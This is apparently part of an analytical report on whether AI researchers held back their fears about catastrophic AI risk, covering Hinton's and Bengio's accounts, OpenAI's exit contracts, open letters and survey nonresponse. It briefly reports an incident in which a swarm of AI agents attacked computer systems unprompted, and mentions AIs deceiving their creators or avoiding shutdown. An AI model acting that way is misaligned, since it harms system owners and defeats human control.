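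In earlier years, Geoffrey Hinton did not yet think the danger was close, so his employer can't explain his silence then. He told *The New York Times* that he had expected machines smarter than people to be at least 30 to 50 years away and had only recently changed his mind. When people asked how he could work on something so dangerous, he used to paraphrase Robert Oppenheimer, who led the atomic bomb project, saying that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it. By 2023 he had stopped saying this, and he told the newspaper that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't.

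### Bengio's explanation

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, has written a longer account of why he came late to the subject, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He writes that for most of a career that began in 1986, he gave little thought to misuse or loss of control because his systems were so far from human ability. In 2019 he read a draft of *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's book on AI risk. He understood the argument "intellectually" but went on feeling good about his own research, "somehow looking the other way".

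When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures. Within a month or two it had impressed him so much that he began to revise his forecast. He had thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, but now he put it at 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. In March 2023 he signed a public letter asking for a pause in AI development.

Bengio thinks attachment to his work delayed him. He writes that researchers want to believe they are doing good, so they push aside the thought that they may have contributed to something terrible, or look for reassuring arguments. In TIME's *Yoshua Bengio*, he compares the experience to believing you have acted well all your life and then hearing that you have been building a bomb.

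Bengio's signature came only a few months after he changed his mind, so he had little time to hide a serious worry. But from 2019 to 2022 he knew the argument and gave it almost no weight, though he mentions no fault he found in it. The norm could lead a researcher to discount an argument in this way without any self-censorship. Bengio himself remarks that AI researchers are used to running many experiments before they draw a conclusion, and that this subject forces them to reason more as social scientists do. But he also believed at the time that human-level AI was far off, which gave him an ordinary reason to work on something else.

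Bengio is also reconstructing his earlier thinking. People who have changed their minds tend to explain their old opinion by bias and their new one by evidence, and he grants that biases probably still affect his thinking. He also still partly accepts the norm. He writes that scientists should avoid claims they can't support, but that the same people, as decision-makers, must take precautions under uncertainty.

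Hinton and Bengio mention an employer, attachment to their work, and the belief that the danger was remote as what held them back. Neither says that he kept quiet to protect his reputation. Both had won the Turing Award and could survive some ridicule, so people with less secure careers are better sources on whether fear for their reputation keeps researchers quiet.

### What researchers told interviewers in 2025

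Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 AI researchers to be interviewed anonymously for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 25 agreed. In August and September 2025, they asked these researchers whether AI would take over AI research and set off the runaway improvement that I. J. Good described in 1965. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier AI companies and four had done so before. Nine were academics, including five doctoral students, and the rest worked for other companies or non-profits. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

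All the participants at frontier companies said they regularly discussed this prospect with colleagues and that their employers encouraged these discussions. Academics more often said they had hardly considered it. One doctoral student said that anyone who raised it at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", although people discussed the same ideas freely in Silicon Valley. A company researcher described the attitude in universities as "you can't talk about this", or you would "lose funding or something". Another company researcher defended "singularity" as a good term "though it is mocked", because nobody can see past the point where a machine rapidly improves itself.

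These remarks are the most direct testimony about reputation, but there are few of them. The remark about funding came from someone outside academia, and the researcher who said people mock "singularity" didn't say which people. None of the three described a particular case of a colleague suffering for speaking.

Field and colleagues trace the academics' scepticism to decades of broken promises about AI and to a peer review system that rewards criticism. A professor told them that in academia, "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". This explanation partly connects earlier failed predictions with reluctance to discuss a future catastrophe, but it is the interviewees' theory about their own profession, and most of them were too young to have worked through the funding cuts of the 1970s and 1980s.

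Many academics in the study had doubts, and they were more likely than company researchers to think that AI would need conceptual breakthroughs before it could do research unaided. The lead interviewer gives three explanations for the divide in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026), and fear of ridicule isn't one of them. People who believe in the technology move to the companies, they then see it exceed expectations at first hand, and the companies have a reason to exaggerate because they have investors to impress. The first explanation alone could produce much of the divide, since the doubters would stay at universities even if nobody hid an opinion.

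The team found participants by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", approaching people from related workshops, and asking participants to recommend others. Researchers who avoided such topics for fear of ridicule would have been hard to find this way, so the interviews offer limited evidence about them. The team did look for people who disagreed with one another, and does not claim to measure a consensus.

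The interviews suggest that company staff talked more freely than academics did, at least at work. This is evidence against employers being the main obstacle, but a company can encourage its researchers to discuss catastrophe with one another and still discourage them from discussing it with a journalist.

### OpenAI's contracts and the "right to warn"

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned, which for some was worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had worked on forecasting and governance there, resigned and refused to sign. He said the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

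Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the threat to do so. Vox then published company documents with such terms and his signature. OpenAI removed the clause and told most former employees that it would not hold them to the agreement.

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had ties to Google DeepMind. *A Right to Warn* listed risks ranging from entrenched inequality to human extinction. The signatories argued that employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account. Whistleblower laws mostly cover illegal acts, and no law yet covered many of the dangers that worried them. They asked companies to stop forbidding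 criticism about risks, to set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board and regulators, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. Hinton, Bengio and Russell endorsed the letter.

All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, as did two of the seven who had left. This is better evidence of fear than a general remark about the atmosphere at work, because these people wanted to speak but did so anonymously. They probably feared an employer or a contract, since colleagues' contempt for forecasting would be unlikely to produce such a clear difference between current and former staff.

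The contracts explain only part of what people left unsaid. A former employee who had agreed not to criticise OpenAI could still predict that AI in general would end in disaster, but the prediction was harder to defend because the best evidence might have come from the company's own models and practices. The agreements did not bind the many researchers who had never worked there. Some people criticised OpenAI despite the pressure. When Jan Leike resigned in May 2024 as joint head of the team responsible for controlling superhuman AI, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

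### What large groups agreed to sign

Researchers have also warned about AI together, in four widely publicised statements. None gave a probability or a date for a catastrophe. The last row below is an essay that Amodei wrote alone.

| Text | Who signed | Date | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | More than 27,000 people by early May, including Bengio, Russell and Elon Musk | None | None |
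| Extinction statement, May 2023 | More than 350 people in AI at its release, including Hinton, Bengio and three company heads | None | None |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates | None for the danger; "in the coming decade" for the companies' goal | None |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, later more | None; automated AI research "could be close" | None |
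| Dario Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Amodei alone | 6 to 12 months for one kind of attack | None for that attack |

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The signatories avoided making predictions by phrasing the largest dangers as questions, such as "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" They also wrote that the larger a system's possible effects, the more confident developers should be in its safety. Huw Price, who signed the letter, bases his argument for a low bar on the same principle.

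Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked early signatories of the letter calling for a six-month pause why they had signed. For *Why They're Worried*, they sent 143 e-mails, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 people. Almost nobody had much hope of a pause, and most did not share the apocalyptic fears in parts of the letter. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". Others signed to attract regulators' attention, to give companies an excuse for caution, or because they agreed with the letter overall. They worried about misinformation, lost jobs and the concentration of power.

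Only a quarter of the people contacted replied, so the proportions mean little. But some of those who replied had signed a text more alarming than they would have written themselves, which complicates the idea that researchers say less in public than they believe.

Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence of 22 words. The statement said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. In a preamble, the organisers wrote that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts shared those concerns. The signatories included Eric Horvitz, who had chaired the 2009 panel that reported "overall skepticism" about such ideas.

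Common knowledge matters if people keep quiet because each wrongly thinks few others agree, which social psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. Suppose 40 researchers in a department of 100 worry about catastrophe, but each believes that only five do. All 40 may stay silent, which makes the low estimate look right. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, thought something like this had happened in AI. He told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed their concerns only in private, and that people wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers".

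Hendrycks had spoken with many of these people, so he was in a good position to know. But he was also running a campaign and had an interest in saying that it had hidden support. His claim was about industry leaders in particular, and some of them had already discussed the danger of superhuman AI in public. Altman had written about it on his blog in 2015, and Shane Legg of DeepMind had spoken about it in 2011.

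In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, asked for much more. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety, including religious leaders and politicians of left and right. The statement gives only one timeframe, a decade, which the organisers took from the companies' stated goal.

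Here a scientific standard of proof counts against the people who want to build the technology, as Price thought it should. That standard could also make the ban last a very long time, because researchers can't experiment on a superintelligence before someone builds one.

### The company employees' statement of 2026

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI down. They wanted to make a slowdown possible later and did not ask for one yet, according to Stan (2026) in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the request. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

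*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) came close to stating the norm. Its signatories wrote that it was "hard to predict exactly how much" automated research would speed up progress, and in the next clause they warned of "a real risk" that AI would advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it.

Some signatories added much less restrained personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and compared it to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, said that the leading laboratories were "very close" to AI that could exceed the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. Stephanie Chan, a Google researcher, wrote that progress kept surprising her however often she updated her predictions. Fewer people would probably have signed the joint text if it had included Gao's wording.

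OpenAI employees hid their names on the 2024 letter, but two years later some of the company's most senior researchers signed the 2026 statement openly. This time, however, their employer agreed with them. They criticised no company, and asked the government to solve a problem that they blamed on competition between companies and countries. The statement is good evidence that employees of these companies could talk about losing control of AI, but it does little to show that they could safely call their own employer reckless.

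### Amodei's essay

Dario Amodei was freer than his employees to write what he liked, though he had investors and customers to consider. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must slow the improvement of their models because AI had begun to speed up its own development. He published the essay on 12 September, days after an employee, Jacob Coxon, resigned over safety, according to a *New York Times* report carried in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026).

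His other reason was a recent incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that act on their own, attacked computer systems without being asked to. One target was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei worried that "in 6–12 months" a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This forecast has a time limit, but it can be only partly checked. He wrote that a swarm "could be capable" of the attack, so he won't necessarily have been wrong if none happens by September 2027.

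Amodei has also distanced himself from others who warn of disaster. In a January 2026 essay, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), he criticised the "doomerism" of 2023 and 2024 for exaggerated language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction". He also wrote that the world was considerably closer to real danger than it had been in 2023. Like Horvitz in 2009, he used a comparison with religion for boundary-work, in his case to present his own warnings as sober.

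Amodei signed the extinction statement in 2023 but thought then that a pause made little sense, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. He compares slowing down at that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. For three years he warned about the risk but rejected a slowdown, so anyone who counted only calls for a slowdown would have recorded him as silent.

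### Why the joint statements contain no numbers

The norm against forecasting could explain the missing dates and probabilities, but so could the need to get hundreds of people to agree on one text. If one signatory puts the risk at 2% and another at 50%, both can call it a priority, but they would not agree on a single figure. Hendrycks told Roose that he had kept the extinction statement short so that people who disagreed about the details could unite behind it.

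Hinton, Bengio and Amodei all signed texts without numbers, but each has given a number when speaking alone. Hinton gave his estimate of 10% to 20% a year and a half after he signed the extinction statement. Bengio told Australia's public broadcaster in July 2023 that he put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at about 20%, and Amodei told an audience in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". For these three, the need to agree seems the better of the two explanations for the lack of numbers in the texts they signed.

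Hinton, Bengio and Amodei may not be typical of the signatories. Interviewers press them for estimates because they are famous, and would never ask an ordinary professor for one. Most signatories have published no estimate. Some may have no firm opinion, and some may think a scientist shouldn't offer one.

### Public disagreement

LeCun signed neither the pause letter nor the extinction statement, but he made his views public. In June 2023, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, he told the BBC that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous". He argued that people would build such machines gradually and would not build one they found to be unsafe. The same month, he and Melanie Mitchell debated Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark in Toronto on whether AI research poses an existential threat. LeCun had a career in AI and an employer that sold it, so attachment and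 commercial interest could have influenced his view as much as they influenced Hinton's earlier one, though this is not evidence that he was wrong.

Other critics objected to how much attention the subject was getting. The pause letter's first reference was to "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper about large language models. The researchers who wrote it published a reply, complaining that the letter exaggerated what AI could do and distracted readers from harm that companies were already causing.

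*Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* (27 June 2023), the *Nature* editorial that Price criticised, took a similar position. It argued that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build one and lets a small group of similar technology executives dominate the discussion of regulation. It said governments should concentrate on biased decisions, surveillance and misinformation. It also reported that many researchers and ethicists *Nature* had spoken to were frustrated by the talk of doomsday.

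In June 2023, *Nature*'s editors called for an end to talk of a future danger from AI. They objected mainly to the consequences of the talk, and much less to scientists making claims that they couldn't test, so the editorial is less of an official statement of the norm against forecasting than it looks. Either objection would make a paper on extinction less welcome, so a researcher who wanted to publish one might not have cared about the difference. The editorial can't have silenced anyone before it appeared, and the best-known warnings had already been published by then.

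The disagreement continued at research conferences. Futurism's *Fear and Loathing* describes the journalist Alex Reisner listening to Bengio warn that AIs might one day deceive their creators and help their owners manipulate public opinion. Reisner complained that Bengio had not mentioned the fake videos already being used to manipulate it, and had placed the catastrophic harms "three to 10 or 20 years" away. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci gave a keynote titled "Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?" By then Bengio was giving time frames to a professional audience, and the critics attacked his priorities.

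### Why testimony cannot count the silent

The share of speakers who say they once hesitated does not show how many researchers are still hesitating. Suppose two fields each have 1,000 researchers. In both, 50 people speak about a danger, and 30 of them say they had hesitated for fear of ridicule. In the first field another 400 are worried but stay silent, while in the second nobody else is worried. A reporter who interviewed all the speakers would hear the same stories in each field and find that 60% had hesitated.

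The same problem affects the 2025 interviews, in which 157 of the 182 people invited did not take part. Some may have feared the subject, some may have thought it foolish, and others were no doubt busy, but the total does not distinguish between these reasons.

The timing of signatures is also weak evidence about whether researchers had censored themselves. If they had, more of them should have spoken once respected colleagues had done so. The extinction statement seems to fit that pattern, because the organisers showed it to Hinton and a few other well-known experts before it reached staff at the AI companies. But organisers of any petition seek famous names first. Many people were also changing their minds that spring because ChatGPT and GPT-4 had surprised them, and they would have been readier to sign regardless of who had signed before them.

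The employees' statement of 2026 is no easier to interpret. It had 1,134 signatures when it was published, 1,224 by Field's count two weeks later, and more than 1,300 according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. Most of the signatories had therefore signed before it was published, and only the organisers know who persuaded whom. Nobody has published a list of those who read it and declined to sign, or their reasons.

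Until Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's agreement and reporters obtained its terms, former employees who kept to the agreement could not tell anyone that it existed, so they could not say that it was holding them back.

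## Surveys of AI researchers and the people who do not answer them

Researchers who say nothing in public may still answer an anonymous questionnaire. If the norm against forecasting, an employer or fear of ridicule keeps them quiet, they should report more concern in the questionnaire than in public. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran one such survey in 2012 and 2013. They invited 549 people from four groups and received 170 answers.

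Müller and Bostrom (2016) explain in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that they avoided terms such as "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence" because these would have linked the questionnaire to one camp. They asked instead about "high-level machine intelligence", a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents gave the year by which they thought there was a 50% chance that it would exist. They were then asked to assume that it would exist at some point and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

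| Group | Answered | Median year for an even chance | Mean probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 18% |
| Participants in two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 24% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2050 | 6% |
| The 100 most cited living authors in AI | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 8% |
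| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 18% |

The overall figure of 18% depends heavily on who answered. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted all three conferences. Participants in those conferences made up 36% of the people invited but gave 68% of the answers. Weighting each group by the number invited lowers the average to about 12%. Even so, the most cited authors gave catastrophe a mean probability of 8%, four years after the AAAI panel had written of scientists' "overall comfort". That mean comes from 29 people, so a few high answers could account for much of it.

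### Refusals on record

Müller and Bostrom knew that sceptics might not reply. Their letter to the most cited authors asked for an answer "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who had attacked the early AI forecasts and had been a keynote speaker at the philosophy conference, refused to take part but let them publish his reasons. He wrote that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided and that even writing such a questionnaire was "a waste of time".

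To find out whether others had stayed away for similar reasons, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them by personal e-mail. Three answered. Two of them were from the group of most cited authors and expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than that group's average, so Müller and Bostrom found no sign that non-respondents expected it later. They admitted that the sample was too small for them to be confident. The 25 who still did not answer may also have been the most likely to share Dreyfus's reasons for staying away.

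Several respondents commented on how hard it is to write good questions, and far fewer on how hard it is to predict. People who agreed to forecast anonymously evidently had few objections to forecasting, but anyone who did object had a good reason not to take part.

An earlier poll, which Müller and Bostrom also describe, suggests how much the audience matters. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI, participants voted in the room with wireless devices. Of 123 people, 41% said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. In the 2012 and 2013 survey, only 4% chose "never" when asked for the year by which there would be an even chance of high-level machine intelligence. The 2006 question set a more demanding standard, which could explain part of the gap. But the 2006 poll also reached people who thought the whole idea was confused, because they were already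 in the room and did not have to open an email to take part.

Donald Michie, a leading British AI researcher, polled 67 British and American computer scientists in about 1972. One question asked about the risk that intelligent machines would ultimately take over human affairs. About half of those who answered it called the risk "negligible", most of the rest called it "substantial", and a few "overwhelming". Michie did not report how many people answered that question. Still, some researchers called the danger substantial in a poll more than thirty years before the AAAI panel attributed such ideas to outsiders.

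### The AI Impacts survey of 2023

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the best-known surveys of AI researchers. In October 2023 it wrote to everyone it could reach who had published at any of six leading AI venues the year before. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports 2,778 responses from 18,459 working addresses, or 15%. The group paid each respondent $50, after a pilot in which people who were offered money replied much more often.

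Each respondent received one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. All three also covered "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so a respondent could give a high probability while expecting people to survive.

| Event | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
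| Human inability to control future AI systems causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because some people gave very high probabilities. Depending on the question, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. On a separate question about "extremely bad" outcomes, with extinction as the example, 38% gave at least 10%.

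The median estimate was higher among respondents asked about extinction from losing control of AI than among those asked about extinction from AI by any route, as it was in 2022. The first cannot be more probable than the second, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Naming a specific cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine. Whatever the reason, respondents cannot have been reporting a settled belief.

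The dates varied even more with the wording. Respondents collectively gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but an even chance that machines could fully automate every occupation only by 2116. Grace and her colleagues found this surprising, because an occupation is made up of tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites the same 69-year gap as a warning about expert surveys, but mistakenly attaches the 2047 date to Müller and Bostrom's easier standard of doing most professions as well as a typical person.

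Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, defended them in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025. She wrote that the group had run another round in 2024 and that the results were "coming soon". A reader later quoted this in the comments and added "bump" as a reminder.

### The University College London survey

In June and July 2024, researchers at University College London (UCL) invited 99,516 authors of recent AI papers to take a survey. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) analyses 4,260 responses. The researchers refused to ask for probabilities of catastrophe. Their main question about danger was open-ended: "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

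Of the 3,718 people who wrote something, 3.4% named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). O'Donovan and colleagues call the low figure for existential risk a "corrective" to the attention that AI safety researchers give to distant dangers, and infer that most researchers see AI as normal technology.

The figure would be higher with broader categories. In other categories, 4.0% named alignment and control, 2.0% named advanced AI, 1.6% gave unspecified fears about safety, and 1.0% named human disempowerment. Adding these to existential risk gives 12.0%, which is an upper limit because one answer could fall into several categories. The categories also sort answers by cause rather than severity, so someone who feared that terrorists would use AI to engineer a plague would probably count under malicious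 use, even though the result could be a catastrophe.

In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, who did most of the sorting, wrote that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about controlling future AI. Karanam still found researchers' concerns far more immediate than talk of extinction suggests.

The two teams measure participation differently. For the UCL survey, O'Donovan and his colleagues give a response rate of 7.6%, which counts the 7,595 people who started it. Only 5,318 finished, or 5.3% of those invited, and the 4,260 responses in the analysis come to 4.3%. AI Impacts contrasts its own 15% with the UCL survey's 4%, which is unfair because the 15% includes everyone who entered any answer. Counting everyone who started, the rates are 15% for AI Impacts and 7.6% for UCL, and counting only those who finished,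 they are about 14% and 5.3%. AI Impacts did better on both measures, though it paid participants and the UCL team did not.

### Why both results can be true

A person's top worry and the probability they give to a disaster are different measures. Suppose 100 researchers all think AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction and an 80% chance of flooding elections with false information. If asked for their greatest worry, all 100 might say false information. None would then have named extinction, even though their median probability for it is 5%.

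The AI Impacts survey contains evidence of this pattern. Respondents rated how much concern eleven possible developments deserved over the next thirty years. For the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme", and no other development scored higher. The same group of researchers gave a median probability of 5% to extinction or disempowerment.

But the low figure for top worries weakens a strong reading of the 5%. We might expect someone who firmly believed in a one-in-twenty chance that everyone would die to worry about that first, since no other harm on the list is nearly as large. Respondents may have produced the number on the spot, pictured something milder than extinction, or thought the danger too distant to trouble them. AI Impacts concedes that some respondents described other disasters in their written comments, and that researchers seem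 to talk more about issues other than extinction.

People also give different numbers when shown different examples. Grace and her colleagues cite a study in which college graduates estimated existential risks from AI. Those who first saw the odds of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, gave answers nearly a million times lower. Grace replies that a researcher who meant one in a million would type 0% or 1%, not 5%. This seems right for people who already have a number in mind, but many may not have one.

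### What nonresponse could hide

Nonresponse bias is the error that arises when the people who answer a survey differ from those who don't. Suppose 15% of the researchers invited to a survey answer it, and 40% of those who answer put the risk of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or more. That group makes up 0.15 × 0.40, or 6%, of everyone invited. The true share could be anywhere from 6%, if none of the other 85% agree with them, to 91%, if all of the other 85% do.

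The usual margin of error doesn't account for people who don't reply. For 2,778 randomly chosen people, it would be about two percentage points either way, while the range from 6% to 91% is 85 points wide. Inviting more people narrows that range only if a larger proportion of them reply. The limits are useless for the median, because when more than half of a group doesn't reply, its true median could be anything from 0% to 100%.

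The same calculation gives wide limits for each survey.

| Survey | Usable answers, as a share of people invited | Result among those who answered | Possible range for everyone invited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 31% | Mean of 18% for existential catastrophe | 6% to 75% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 15% | About 40% give extinction or similar at least 10% | 6% to 91% |
| UCL, 2024 | 3.7% for the open question | 3.4% name existential risk as top worry | 0.1% to 96% |

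The ends of these ranges are very unlikely, since each requires all non-respondents to think alike. If non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to give a risk of 10% or more, the true share would be 23%. It would be below 10% only if fewer than 5% of non-respondents held that view, compared with 40% of respondents. A difference that large is possible but would need an explanation.

AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that worried researchers were more likely than sceptics to answer its survey. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 95% of people who answered one question finished the survey, so few quit when extinction came up. People who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of machines smarter than humans gave the same median of 5%, so it is hard to attribute that median to people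 with a strong interest in the subject.

Some people look at the questions and leave. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, declined to answer after reading them because he thought they took the danger for granted. Grace estimates that about 15% of people who open the survey leave without answering anything, which would be roughly 490 people in 2023. If all of them put the risk below 10%, including them would lower the share who put it at 10% or more from 40% to 34%.

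About 15,000 researchers never opened the survey, and much less is known about them. Women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate and generally expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also replied less often, but they gave higher probabilities of extinction, so their lower response rate would have lowered the overall estimate. In 2024 AI Impacts added a link for people to explain why they were declining, and twelve people out of tens of thousands used it. Two of them feared that such research would build support for slowing AI or draw attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems", among other consequences.

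O'Donovan and his colleagues expect some self-selection in their survey too, but they have less evidence about its direction. They offered no payment, and their respondents may have been unusually interested in the social effects of AI.

### Smaller surveys and selected audiences

Whom a survey invites can affect its results even more than who replies. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that organisers of a public event at Harvard University asked the audience a version of the AI Impacts extinction question before the discussion began. The median answer was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the researchers' 5%. The question differed slightly and more than two years had passed since the researchers answered, but the main reason for the gap is probably that people who go to an event about AI risk are already worried about it.

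The same caution applies to a February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders. The organisers of the Summit on Existential Security surveyed their invitees and published answers from the 59 who agreed. One critic complained of an "echo chamber", in which organisers invite people who share their general outlook, ask them to read memos by its best-known members, and then present the results as the views of the field's leaders. The survey is useful for learning what that circle thinks, but it can't show how common those views are among AI researchers.

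For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) e-mailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 answers. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, and 42% that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. If everyone answered the first two questions, at least 20% agreed both that researchers should be concerned and that the risks are overstated.

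A researcher could hold both opinions, thinking that a risk deserves study but that loud warnings are wrong about its size. A reporter could therefore truthfully quote the 77% to show that researchers are alarmed, or the 43% to show that they are sceptical.

Many of Field's respondents knew little about the arguments. Some 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AIs with different final goals would tend to seek the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding shutdown, or had heard only the name. The respondents least familiar with such ideas were also the least concerned. Field suggests that explaining the concepts should come first, but concern could also lead to familiarity, since worried people have more reason to read about the subject. About 9% of the sample were safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship programme that Field had also joined.

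AAAI's own 2025 survey drew 475 responses. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current methods would produce AGI, which is also a forecast, though a sceptical one. They also describe a survey by Luye Bao and colleagues of 2,352 AI scientists, 41% of whom saw both high risks and high benefits in AI. Only 8% of the people invited to take Bao's survey replied.

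Opinion about the speed of AI development may have shifted since 2023. In that year's AI Impacts survey, 35% of respondents said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 27% preferred the current speed and 38% wanted it faster. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. The 2023 question concerned all AI progress, while the later one concerned only the most advanced systems. The weight the new majority deserves also depends on the response rate. If a tenth of those invited replied, a bare majority of respondents would confirm the agreement of only about 5% of everyone invited.

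### Private answers and public statements

In some years, but not others, researchers have been more worried in private than the public debate suggested. In AI Impacts' first survey, in 2016, the median respondent gave a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. The same year, Stanford's hundred-year study reported "no cause for concern" about an imminent threat. Both could be right, because the danger could be real but not imminent. But a member of the public who read only the Stanford report would hardly have guessed the survey's result.

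By the time the UCL team sent out its questions in 2024, extinction was in the headlines, but very few researchers named it as their main worry. O'Donovan and his colleagues concluded that a small number of powerful voices had made researchers seem more preoccupied with extinction than they were. Earlier public statements may still have understated researchers' concern.

The timing of public warnings gives some support to the idea that researchers had been holding back. Between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, Geoffrey Hinton left Google, hundreds of researchers signed the statement on extinction, the subject became respectable, and public warnings became much more common. If most researchers had changed their minds that year, their anonymous answers should have changed too. But the medians for the two extinction questions asked in both years stayed at 5% and 10%. On the broader question,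 the share of respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because only 149 people answered one of the two extinction questions in 2022 and only 162 answered the other. The people who began to speak out in 2023 were also a small part of the field, so a few hundred of them could have changed their minds without moving the median among thousands of researchers. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio say they changed their minds.

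Anonymous respondents are much more willing to give probabilities than people who sign statements. In 2023, at least 95% of the researchers who took the AI Impacts survey answered each of its two types of question about extinction. *Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,386 company employees have signed, gives no probability. Bengio and Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the AAAI panel, let AI Impacts thank them by name for taking part, but their answers stayed anonymous. Privacy may explain the difference, but so may the need to agree on the wording of a joint statement.

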